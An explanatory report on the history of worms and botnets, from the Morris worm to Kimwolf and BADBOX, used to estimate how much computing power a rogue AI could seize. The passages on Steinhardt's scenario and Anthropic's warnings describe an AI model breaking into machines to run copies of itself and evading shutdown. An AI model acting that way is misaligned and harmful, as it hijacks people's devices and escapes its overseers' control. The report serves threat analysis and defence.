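# Botnets, worms and cryptojacking as precedents for a rogue AI seizing computing power

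## What botnets and worms are, and why they bear on rogue AI

A botnet is a set of computers that one remote operator controls without their owners' consent. Criminals build botnets with malware, software that breaks into a machine or abuses it, and use them to send spam, flood websites with traffic, steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. The biggest botnets have included millions of machines. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, and several of the largest botnets grew that way. Worms have troubled the internet since 1988, so engineers, police forces and courts have almost forty years of experience with such malware.

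A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operator. It would need hardware to run on, and the developer could switch off the hardware where it started. Some writers have suggested that it might take over other people's computers instead. Botnets are the closest precedent, and they offer at least a rough way to estimate how much usable computing power such a system could hold, and for how long.

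### Worms, viruses and botnets

Researchers wrote the earliest worms to make use of idle computers. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 networked computers stood idle for long periods, especially at night. The idea came from a "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel. Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and when a segment stopped responding, the others found another idle machine and copied the program to it. The worms could take over only idle machines that accepted a request to restart from the network. One small worm still malfunctioned overnight and crashed machines all over the building, some of them behind locked doors. The researchers stopped every segment with an emergency message they had prepared in advance, then had to restart 100 machines.

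The word "worm" took on a worse meaning six years later, when a program now known as the Morris worm began breaking into university and research computers across the United States on 2 November 1988. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) used the episode to distinguish worms from viruses, which the press had confused. A worm runs independently and passes a complete working copy of itself to other machines, while a virus inserts itself into another program and does nothing until that program runs. A macro virus, for instance, sits inside a document and becomes active when somebody opens it.

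The boundary has since blurred. In its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the classic categories but warns that many, if not most, current specimens combine several methods of infection, and that responders now follow largely the same procedure for all of them. The remaining difference is speed, since malware that needs someone to open a file can spread only as fast as people open files.

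"Botnet", by contrast, describes who controls the infected machines and leaves open how the malware reached them. According to NIST's glossary entry *Botnet*, criminals typically break in with Trojans, programs that look harmless and do not copy themselves, and then organise the infected machines into a network that they manage remotely. Each machine in the network is a bot. It carries out the operator's commands in the background while seeming to its owner to work normally, as IEEE's *Botnet* points out. The Morris worm never formed a botnet because nobody controlled it after it was released. Mirai was both a worm and a botnet. In 2016 it spread through cameras, routers and video recorders, which its operators then used to attack websites they chose.

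Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer or cloud account to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Smominru, a botnet of hijacked Windows machines that mined the currency Monero, is a well-known example. A thief can also do it without a botnet by running mining software in a single stolen cloud account.

A hijacked machine goes through four stages, whatever the malware. Malware infects it, it receives orders, it does work, and the operator eventually loses it. The operator can lose it through cleanup, when someone removes the malware or throws the machine away, or through a shutdown, when defenders cut the operator's channel. After a shutdown, the machine is still infected but no longer receives orders. The Morris worm was cleaned up quickly. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart and circulated fixes for the flaws it used, and Reynolds reports that most computers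 were free of it within 48 to 72 hours.

The stages also affect one another. Users noticed the Morris worm because so many copies were running on each machine that other programs slowed down. Later malware authors learned from cases like this, and by 2013 NIST described a general shift from fast, conspicuous malware to kinds that spread slowly and quietly. Heavy work reveals an infection, which is a problem for anyone who wants stolen machines for their computing power.

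### How orders reach the machines

The simplest arrangement uses a command server, a computer from which the operator sends orders to the bots. Queens University's *Learn About Viruses, Bots, Malware and Trojans* describes how the bots make the first contact by connecting back to this central server. They do so because home routers usually block unrequested connections from outside, whereas a connection that begins inside the home looks much like ordinary web browsing. A command server lets the operator see every bot and reach all of them quickly, but it also gives defenders a single target. If they find the server and persuade its hosting company or a court to disconnect it, all the bots stop receiving orders at the same time, unless the malware has a backup address.

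A domain generation algorithm lets malware find its orders without relying on a fixed address. It computes a changing list of web addresses, often from the date, so that every bot has the same list on the same day. The operator runs the same code, registers one of the addresses and leaves orders there, and the bots try the addresses in turn until one responds. If the code produces 1,000 addresses a day, defenders who want to silence the botnet must block or register all of them every day, while the operator needs only one. But anyone who extracts the code from a captured copy of the malware can compute the future lists too. Defenders can then register an address before the operator does and draw the bots to a sinkhole, a server under the defenders' control. There they can count the machines that report in, but they can't necessarily issue commands, since a careful operator builds the malware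 to reject any order that lacks the right cryptographic signature.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass orders to one another instead of taking them from a central server, so police have no single server to seize. Each bot keeps a short list of other bots' addresses, and the operator sends an order to a few bots, which relay it to the rest. Delivery is slower and less certain than with a central server. Bots must also accept messages from machines they have never contacted before, so defenders can pose as bots, map the network and feed it false addresses until the real bots lose touch with each other. Many home computers cannot receive incoming connections, so the minority that can receive them carry most of the traffic.

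### The proposal that an AI could live on a botnet

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a concrete scenario of this kind. A successor to the language model GPT-4, trained in 2030, surpasses people at programming and hacking and equals them at planning. A user asks it to compile everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for several weeks. Training has given the model a persistent tendency to gather information, and more computing power would let it gather faster, so it breaks into machines that contain graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) and runs more copies of itself there. The largest data centres are too well guarded, but smaller ones or massive botnets provide enough hardware for thousands of copies. Steinhardt calculates that 2,600 copies could do 50 years of work (about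 2,600 weeks) in one week, if the work can be split evenly among them.

Steinhardt thought each of his four scenarios too specific to be likely. He put the chance that something like any given one of them is possible, with a system that capable, at between 3 and 20 per cent. That estimate does not cover whether a system would try it and succeed. He leaned towards data centres over consumer machines. Engineers he consulted thought that running a large model on scattered consumer machines would be very difficult and might leave only a thousandth of the computing power usable. A security researcher would not give a narrow range for the size of botnet an AI could build. Steinhardt found another of his scenarios more plausible than the physics one. In it, a government trains a model to attack a chosen target and to make smaller versions of itself that fit whatever computers it captures, which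 eases the hardware problem. Some of the copies then spread beyond the target.

Other writers imagine a rogue AI that doesn't use a botnet. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an escaped AI that places copies of itself in "scattered datacenters" and steals money to pay for larger projects. Datacenter hardware is far better suited to running an AI than a botnet's machines are, but it belongs to companies that meter its use and bill for it.

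The botnet version returned to public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In October, Anthropic published a post about replicating models, one of several recent experiments with AI-driven worms, including the cheap one covered in *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026). The company argued that such a replicator would be hard to stop because it has "no centralized point to shut off" (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*). The same claim is often made about peer-to-peer botnets, so we can test it against their history. Cybersecurity experts had objected to Amodei's warning because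 they thought the size of the models would make them hard to copy between machines, and that an escaped model would not find enough hardware to run on its own, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

People also disagree about the word "rogue". Some researchers told Ortutay that it wrongly credits AI agents with purposes of their own, when the agents in recent incidents were following human instructions. The dispute matters for blame and prevention but much less for hardware, since a model needs the same memory and chips whether it is following a criminal's orders, pursuing a badly specified task or doing something nobody asked for.

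### What a model needs, and why counting machines is not enough

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and it has three hardware requirements.

A rogue AI needs enough memory to keep its weights where the processor can reach them quickly. The models that Anthropic discussed as candidates for small devices have up to 30 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes at the common two bytes per weight. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 15 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. That fits on a good gaming computer but is far too large for a typical security camera or home router.

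A language model needs a processor that does arithmetic quickly. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. A 30-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token. The processor must also read those weights from memory again for each token, so a fast chip with slow memory is idle most of the time.

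A model too large for any single machine also needs fast links between machines. Suppose an operator splits the 60-gigabyte model across twenty home computers with 3 gigabytes to spare on each. For every token, each computer does its share of the calculation and sends the result to the next, and the model cannot start on the following token until the last computer has finished. If each hand-over takes a twentieth of a second, which is reasonable for home connections, the hand-overs alone take a full second per token. One of Steinhardt's engineers also guessed a second or more per token. The chain can work on several texts at once, which raises total output, but each text is still produced slowly. Links between chips inside a data centre are thousands of times faster.

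Traditional botnet jobs have none of these requirements. Each machine can send spam or flood a website independently of the others, and even a cheap camera with a decent internet connection can help flood a website. Cryptocurrency mining also divides well, since each machine can make its own guesses at the same puzzle. For work like this, twice as many similar machines accomplish about twice as much, so the size of a botnet is a fair measure of its strength.

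The number of machines in a botnet is a poor measure of its capacity for AI work. A million cameras might not hold one usable copy of a model between them, while a few thousand gaming computers, each with room for a whole compressed model, could run a few thousand copies without any links between the computers. Steinhardt estimated that ten million machines would provide 3 × 10^15 operations per second if they had slow processors working at a tenth of their capacity, and 9 × 10^19, or 30,000 times as many, if three in ten had a modern accelerator chip.

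Losing machines also disrupts a split model more than it disrupts a spam botnet. A spam botnet that loses one machine in twenty sends about 5 per cent less spam, but a model split across twenty machines stops if any one of them drops out, for example because its owner switches it off. If each computer is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all twenty are available together only about 36 per cent of the time. The operator can keep spares or recruit a replacement for each lost machine, much as Shoch and Hupp did at Xerox, but a new machine cannot help until it has received its 3 gigabytes of weights, which takes twenty minutes at 20 megabits per second.

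## How worms spread, from the Morris worm to Conficker

An operator has to keep replacing lost machines, and worms have captured machines faster than any other malware. Studies of four outbreaks between 1988 and 2008 show how quickly a worm can spread, what makes it stop, and how much control its author has afterwards.

### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a simple model of worm growth from Code Red, which had infected hundreds of thousands of web servers the summer before. In the model, every infected machine picks internet addresses at random and attacks whatever it finds there. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost all its targets are still clean. Then

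da/dt = K a (1 − a)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share grows. The right side includes a because more infected machines do more searching, and (1 − a) because attacking an already infected machine gains nothing. Once half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of the searches that find a vulnerable machine find one that is already infected.

At the start a is tiny, (1 − a) is almost exactly 1, and the equation reduces to da/dt = K a. That is exponential growth: after t hours the infected population is e^(Kt) times its original size. It has doubled when e^(Kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 divided by K. Later the (1 − a) factor takes over. The number of new infections per hour peaks when half the vulnerable machines have the worm, then falls towards zero. The full solution is the S-shaped logistic curve that epidemiologists use,

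a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm reaches half its targets. Since a can approach 1 but never exceed it, the number of vulnerable machines caps the total. A faster worm reaches the cap sooner and ends up with no more machines than a slow one.

K depends on how fast each copy searches and how common vulnerable machines are among the addresses it tries. Patching therefore lowers the cap and slows the worm's approach to it. The model leaves out patching, however. It assumes that the vulnerable population stays fixed, that every machine searches equally fast and that infected machines stay infected. These assumptions are reasonable for an outbreak that lasts a few hours, but not over the months that matter to a botnet operator.

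### The Morris worm

The Morris worm of November 1988 fits the model badly because it hardly needed to guess addresses. It read the names of other computers from files on each machine it entered and tried those. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it got in. The worm exploited flaws in two common network services, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed weak passwords and used settings that let people log in from a trusted machine without a password. It could run on only two families of computer, which limited its reach. Machines at the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts in twelve hours, all of which failed because none of the machines was susceptible.

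Copies of the worm on the same machine were supposed to check for one another, and when two met, one would quit. One copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford suggests that the author may have wanted to stop defenders from planting a decoy that would make real copies quit. He thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) puts more emphasis on faults in the check itself, which often failed when several copies arrived together or when the machine was already slow. Even a copy that was due to quit spent some time guessing passwords first.

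Re-infection made the worm spread faster, since each extra copy attacked its targets in a different order, but it also made the worm obvious. Within about an hour of infection, the load on a gateway machine at the University of Utah climbed to 100, when it was normally below 10 at that time of night. Spafford's machines at Purdue University were so busy that he could not read the email warning him about the worm.

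Accounts usually say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT that week, trace the number to two MIT staff who spoke to a television crew on the evening of 3 November. The staff said that the internet had about 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT, which was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained how that percentage could be applied to the whole internet, but many wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Spafford puts the share at less than 5 per cent, which would mean fewer than 3,000 computers, but he gives no count to support it. His figure is also hard to reconcile with a report from Stanford that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus alone.

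Berkeley's programmers published their first countermeasures within about twelve hours of the worm's release. The fixes spread more slowly than the worm had, because many sites had disconnected from the network or switched off their mail. An anonymous warning with correct advice sat for 20 hours on a mail relay that was out of service. Even so, most machines were back on the network by 8 November, although monitors recorded attacks from a few surviving copies until early December. Recovery was easier because the infected machines mostly belonged to universities and laboratories, where staff maintained them and the people who understood the software knew one another.

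### Code Red

Code Red infected computers with a different sort of owner. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, which many people ran at home or in small businesses, some probably without knowing it. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared in mid-July. It spread slowly because a programming error made every copy work through the same lists of "random" addresses, so new copies mostly attacked machines that older copies had already tried. A corrected version began to spread around 10:00 Universal Time on 19 July.

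*The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) counted 359,104 infected hosts in about 13 hours. Moore and Shannon monitored large blocks of unused addresses, where any incoming connection is suspicious. They call the count a lower bound because they saw only a sample of the worm's attacks. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Its growth slowed during the evening and stopped at midnight, when it was programmed to stop spreading and prepare an attack on the White House website.

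The model describes that day well. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to attack records from a single site and found K = 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes. In the model, a worm that starts on one machine among 359,000 infects half of them in about 7.1 hours. The fitted curve reaches the halfway point just before 17:00, about seven hours after the worm appeared. The model also predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute, somewhat more than Moore and Shannon observed, though their monitoring had a gap around the time of the peak.

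Code Red existed only in a machine's memory, so restarting the machine removed the worm but left the machine vulnerable. On 19 July, so many infected hosts were searching for targets that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. When the worm was scheduled to spread again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues measured K at only 0.7 per hour and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its earlier level. But Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, or 77 per cent of the July figure. The two results are difficult to reconcile, but both suggest that many owners had still not applied the patch after nearly two weeks of publicity.

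Two other worms that year spread in ways the model doesn't capture. Code Red II, which was unrelated to Code Red despite its name, mostly tried addresses close to its own, which let it spread rapidly inside an organisation once it had got past the firewall. Nimda used at least five routes, including email and the back doors that Code Red II had left. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nimda attacks rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

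### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which is a lower bound because an error in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

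Slammer spread quickly because it was small. Code Red had to open a connection to each address, and it spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, which early on averaged about 4,000 a second.

Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each would take 2 minutes and 18 seconds if growth were unhindered. The shortage of fresh targets towards the end adds little, since with the same K the logistic curve reaches 90 per cent of 75,000 machines after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The real worm took several minutes longer, mainly because of congestion. After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million packets a second across the whole internet and could not send many more, because its copies were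 competing for the same links. Shared among 75,000 machines, that is only about 730 packets a second each, less than a fifth of the early rate. Slammer's own traffic therefore lowered K, which the model treats as constant.

Moore and colleagues also put K at 7 per minute, which by the formula above gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, not the published 8.5. With that K, the population grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 8.6 seconds, an interval usually called the time constant. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) calls the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", in a passage that the blog post *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes. Confusing the time constant with the doubling time could also explain why the Slammer papers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes when K = 1.8 per hour implies 23. If 5.9 seconds is right, the 16.2 doublings would have taken about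 a minute and a half, and congestion delayed the worm more than the 8.5-second figure implies.

Slammer spread too fast for any human response to keep up. Many network operators began to block its packets within an hour, which relieved the congestion but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all of its targets. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and an emergency call centre that lost its data-entry terminals. These were all side effects of the traffic, since Slammer was programmed only to spread. Moore and colleagues also warn that speed makes small groups of vulnerable machines worth attacking. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour, whereas worm authors previously had little hope of finding such rare targets by random search. This matters for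 a rogue AI, which would be looking for the minority of machines with enough memory and a fast processor.

A rogue AI, however, could not copy itself nearly as fast as Slammer. The compressed 30-billion-weight model described earlier takes up 15 gigabytes, about 37 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and a connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes 100 minutes to send it. If every machine that holds the model passes it to one other machine at a time, the number of copies doubles every 100 minutes at best, and 16.2 doublings take 27 hours. That is still faster than most owners install a patch, but it gives defenders time to react, which they did not have with Slammer. Internet providers can also fairly easily spot home connections that upload at full speed for hours.

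### Conficker

Nobody could give the Morris worm, Code Red or Slammer new orders after release. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a more careful author could keep control of a worm by sending it cryptographically signed updates, which would keep it dangerous long after the first outbreak. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, worked much this way.

Conficker entered Windows computers through a flaw in the service that shares files and printers over a network. Microsoft had considered the flaw serious enough to patch outside its monthly schedule, and released the fix on 23 October, about four weeks before the worm appeared. Conficker still infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. A second version, released at the end of December, could also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. These routes let it reach office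 networks behind firewalls and some machines that had the patch.

Phillip Porras, Hassen Saïdi and Vinod Yegneswaran of SRI International, a research institute, analysed the worm in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (2009). Each of the first two versions used a domain generation algorithm that produced 250 web addresses a day. An infected machine tried these addresses in search of a file to download and run, and it accepted only files signed by the operators.

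Researchers began registering the addresses themselves within weeks. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition later known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members included security companies, university researchers, the registries that run top-level domains such as .com and .org, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors. The group computed each version's addresses in advance and registered or blocked them before the operators could register them. One version produced 250 addresses a day, or about 91,000 a year, in a handful of top-level domains. Registering or blocking that many was a lot of work but manageable.

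The operators responded in March with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them country-specific. The Working Group had only a few weeks to persuade registries around the world to block the names in advance, and some of the names turned out to belong to legitimate websites.

The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach the infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses on any day, so a single address that the defenders failed to block would reach about 1 per cent of the machines. An operator with one such address every day for a month would still reach only about a quarter of them. The same version added a peer-to-peer channel, which the Working Group could not close by registering names.

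Little happened on 1 April, which surprised much of the press. About a week later the operators sent an update through the peer-to-peer channel that installed a spam program called Waledac on some machines. On others it installed a fake antivirus product that told people their computers were infected and asked for payment to clean them. The operators designed the update to delete itself on 3 May and leave the earlier version of Conficker in place. Researchers have documented no other substantial use of the botnet, which had millions of machines and which commentators had feared could knock whole countries offline.

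Nobody has established why the operators stopped there. The attention was probably a large part of the reason, since researchers would have immediately spotted any new address they registered or file they released, and there was a reward for identifying them. The Working Group's 2011 lessons-learned report counts keeping the worm's authors from using the botnet as the group's main success, and failing to clean the infected computers as its main failure. Large numbers of those computers kept trying to contact the blocked addresses for years.

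## Botnets of cameras, routers and television boxes

Conficker infected personal computers, which could install updates and warn their owners. Households have since bought large numbers of internet-connected appliances that often do neither, such as security cameras, routers, video recorders and television boxes. These "Internet of Things" (IoT) devices run day and night, and hardly anyone checks on them. They have made up most of the largest botnets of the past ten years.

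### Mirai

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. Like Code Red, it tried internet addresses at random, but at first it got in by guessing passwords instead of exploiting a software flaw. Manufacturers shipped many devices with standard passwords, and owners rarely changed them. Mirai carried a list of 62 username and password pairs and tried ten, chosen at random, on each device it found. Each visit therefore had roughly a one-in-six chance of getting into a device that used one of the listed pairs. After a successful login, the bot reported the device's address and password to a server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the device's processor. Mirai therefore depended on its operators' servers to grow, unlike Slammer, whose copies spread on their own.

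Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked the outbreak for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million mostly unused addresses, much as Moore and Shannon had done for Code Red. They could recognise Mirai's probes because its code took a shortcut, setting each probe's sequence number, which is normally random, to the address it was being sent to. They recorded 116.2 billion such packets, when they would have expected about 86 by chance. The packets came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than there were infected devices, because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. The researchers therefore counted only the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

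In the first minute, 834 devices began scanning, and within ten minutes Mirai had infected 11,000. The operators had probably prepared a list of victims, since a single rented server had scanned the internet for two hours earlier that night. After 20 hours the botnet had 64,500 devices. Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but growth must have slowed, because at that rate the botnet would have gone from 11,000 devices to 64,500 in a little over three hours. They suggest that weak hardware, slow connections, the need to guess passwords or an overloaded loader may have held Mirai back.

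Like Code Red, Mirai disappeared when a device restarted, but the password stayed the same and another bot could soon find the device again. The growth equation for Code Red needs one more term to include this. If infected devices restart at a rate of L per hour, then

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − L a

and growth stops when a = 1 − L/K. While a is still tiny, the infected population grows at a rate of K − L, which a 75-minute doubling time puts at 0.55 per hour. Suppose that each device restarts once a week on average, so that L is 1/168, or about 0.006 per hour. The botnet then settles at about 99 per cent of the vulnerable devices. With the much slower average growth between the tenth minute and the twentieth hour, about 0.09 per hour, it would still settle at about 94 per cent. Restarts alone hardly shrink a botnet that never stops scanning.

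Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, then reached 600,000 at the end of November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote-management service of home routers. Deutsche Telekom quickly patched its customers' routers, which were among the targets, through an automatic update system, and the European networks that had briefly been among the worst affected dropped off that list within two weeks. By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 infected devices remained. Much of the decline was concentrated in a few networks. On Telefónica Colombia's, for example, the number of bots fell by 38,589, or 98.5 per cent, which suggests that the provider had intervened. Ten networks had held 44 per cent of all infections at the time of the first big attacks, so a few companies could remove a large part of the botnet.

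The operators used Mirai for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. On 21 September 2016, they flooded Krebs on Security, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits per second. If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part, each had to send only 2 or 3 megabits per second. A month later, another attack disrupted Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses, and made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services, because the attacked Dyn addresses all served Sony's PlayStation network.

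### Rivals for the same devices

On 30 September 2016, between those two attacks, somebody published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. Competing versions appeared within weeks, and Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. Mirai already shut down competing malware on a device and closed the services it had entered through, and now the versions also removed one another. Their operators attacked each other's servers too, with 47 of the 484 command-server addresses targeted by Mirai attacks.

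By mid-October, the Mirai botnet that had attacked Krebs was no longer the largest, and a different one attacked Dyn. The November peak of 600,000 devices is a total for all versions of Mirai, so probably no single operator ever had that many. A rogue AI that depended on such devices would have to keep criminals from taking them over.

Mirai's code is still in use. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) puts the peak of one descendant, Satori, at almost 700,000 devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) monitored the two most popular variants at the same time and found very little overlap between their infected addresses, which suggests that by then they were infecting different devices. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, August 2026) reported a new descendant that relays other people's traffic through the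 devices it infects, a business that larger botnets had already entered.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru emerged in 2024 and spread through routers, cameras and video recorders. In September 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, the internet company Cloudflare recorded an Aisuru attack of 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 48 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs. It lasted 69 seconds. Measurements by the network operator Lumen, reported in Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*, show the botnet growing that month from about 50,000 devices a day to nearly 200,000. US authorities had just shut down a rival botnet called Rapper Bot, and Aisuru may well have picked up some of its devices. If 200,000 devices carried out the attack, each sent about 150 megabits per second, which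 takes a fast home connection, so more devices may have taken part than Lumen could see.

Home routers shielded many devices from Mirai by blocking unrequested connections. Aisuru's operators got around this with a second botnet, Kimwolf, which targeted television boxes running Google's Android software. Kimwolf spread through residential proxies, services that make a customer's traffic seem to come from an ordinary household by routing it through other people's home internet connections, often without the owners' informed consent. Software on a device in the home relays the traffic, and Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf targeted proxy software preinstalled on more than a thousand models of unofficial television box.

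Many proxy services let customers connect to the home's network as well as the public internet. Kimwolf's operators used such services to reach devices behind the router, including the television boxes themselves. Many of the boxes had a maintenance interface switched on that required no password. The router didn't block this traffic because the proxy software had opened the connection from inside the network.

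Kimwolf grew much faster than Mirai had. Lumen counted about 800,000 infected devices by mid-October 2025, after the number of new bots had risen by 300 per cent in a week. The Chinese security firm XLab put the total at around 1.8 million in December, as reported in Digital Watch's *Android botnet Kimwolf infects nearly two million smart devices*. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, estimated more than 2 million in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) reports that Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses a week, so here too addresses far outnumbered devices.

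Defenders slowed Kimwolf most by closing its route through the proxies. IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy provider whose network Kimwolf had used, blocked access to customers' local networks on 27 December. Synthient published details of the weakness on 2 January, and dozens of other providers then fixed it. Blocking traffic to the command servers worked less well. Lumen blocked more than 550 of them in four months, but the operators usually had new ones running within hours.

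The operators also made their servers harder to cut off. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* examines a version that researchers found on 3 February 2026, after defenders had twice disrupted the botnet's domains in December. This version looked up its command server's address in a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain registrar can delete the record. If that failed, it used a server reached through Tor, a network that can hide a server's location. Kimwolf still relied on central command servers rather than peer-to-peer control, but its devices could find a replacement server without the domain names that defenders usually seize.

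### After the seizure of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers used by the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the four botnets together infected more than three million devices and issued over 316,000 attack commands, about 200,000 of them from Aisuru. It puts their largest attacks at about 30 terabits per second. On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, Krebs on Security reported the next day.

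The U.S. Justice Department describes the March operation as an attempt to disrupt the botnets' communications, prevent new infections and limit further attacks. It doesn't mention cleaning the three million devices, and neither the authorities nor their partners appear to have published a count of those still infected. Most are probably still vulnerable, because the seizure did not change passwords, switch off maintenance interfaces or remove preinstalled proxy software, and few owners would have known they had anything to fix.

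Other operators had already begun to compete for these devices when the seizure was announced, and several botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading since January (Krebs on Security, 2026). Kimwolf itself broke into much smaller botnets, which network operators found far easier to handle. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs on Security, 2026) attributes the breakup largely to the proxy providers' repairs. The evidence suggests that Kimwolf's operators lost control of most of their devices within months, and that many of the devices passed to somebody else.

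### Devices infected before sale

The BADBOX 2.0 botnet comprised more than 10 million television boxes and similar devices, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). The devices ran an open-source version of Android without Google's security checks. Some were sold with the malware already installed, others downloaded it from a server when first switched on, and others got it from unofficial app shops (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). The operators made money mainly from advertising fraud, using the devices to generate fake views of adverts.

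BADBOX 2.0 also depended on the proxy trade. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's researchers, who found that IPIDEA's software had helped add devices to the BADBOX 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, and that criminals then used IPIDEA's proxies to control them. Google took legal action against IPIDEA's network in January 2026. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports that the action removed millions of devices from the network but impaired only part of its infrastructure.

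In July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a commercial proxy service, and seized hundreds of domains. The service ran on Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. Its software came bundled with cheap televisions, streaming boxes and unofficial apps, without any clear request for consent, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). In a single week in June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using NetNut's connections. NetNut's owner, the NASDAQ-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies, said it would cooperate with the authorities and help hold to account anyone who had misused its infrastructure.

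A proxy company can replace lost devices without infecting new ones. Google observed that after earlier disruptions, operators bought capacity from competitors and became resellers. The same device may also serve several brands at once, so adding up these networks' published sizes would count some devices more than once.

The most recent case, announced on 2 November 2026, involved a manufacturer that had passed Google's security tests. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*, Google accuses Videostrong Technology, a Chinese maker of television boxes, of deliberately building a backdoor into its products and selling access to criminals. The tests missed the malicious code because it arrived only after the customer first switched the box on. The botnet included more than 1.3 million boxes, and Google expects that shutting down the criminals' own command domains will cut off at least 10 million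 other devices.

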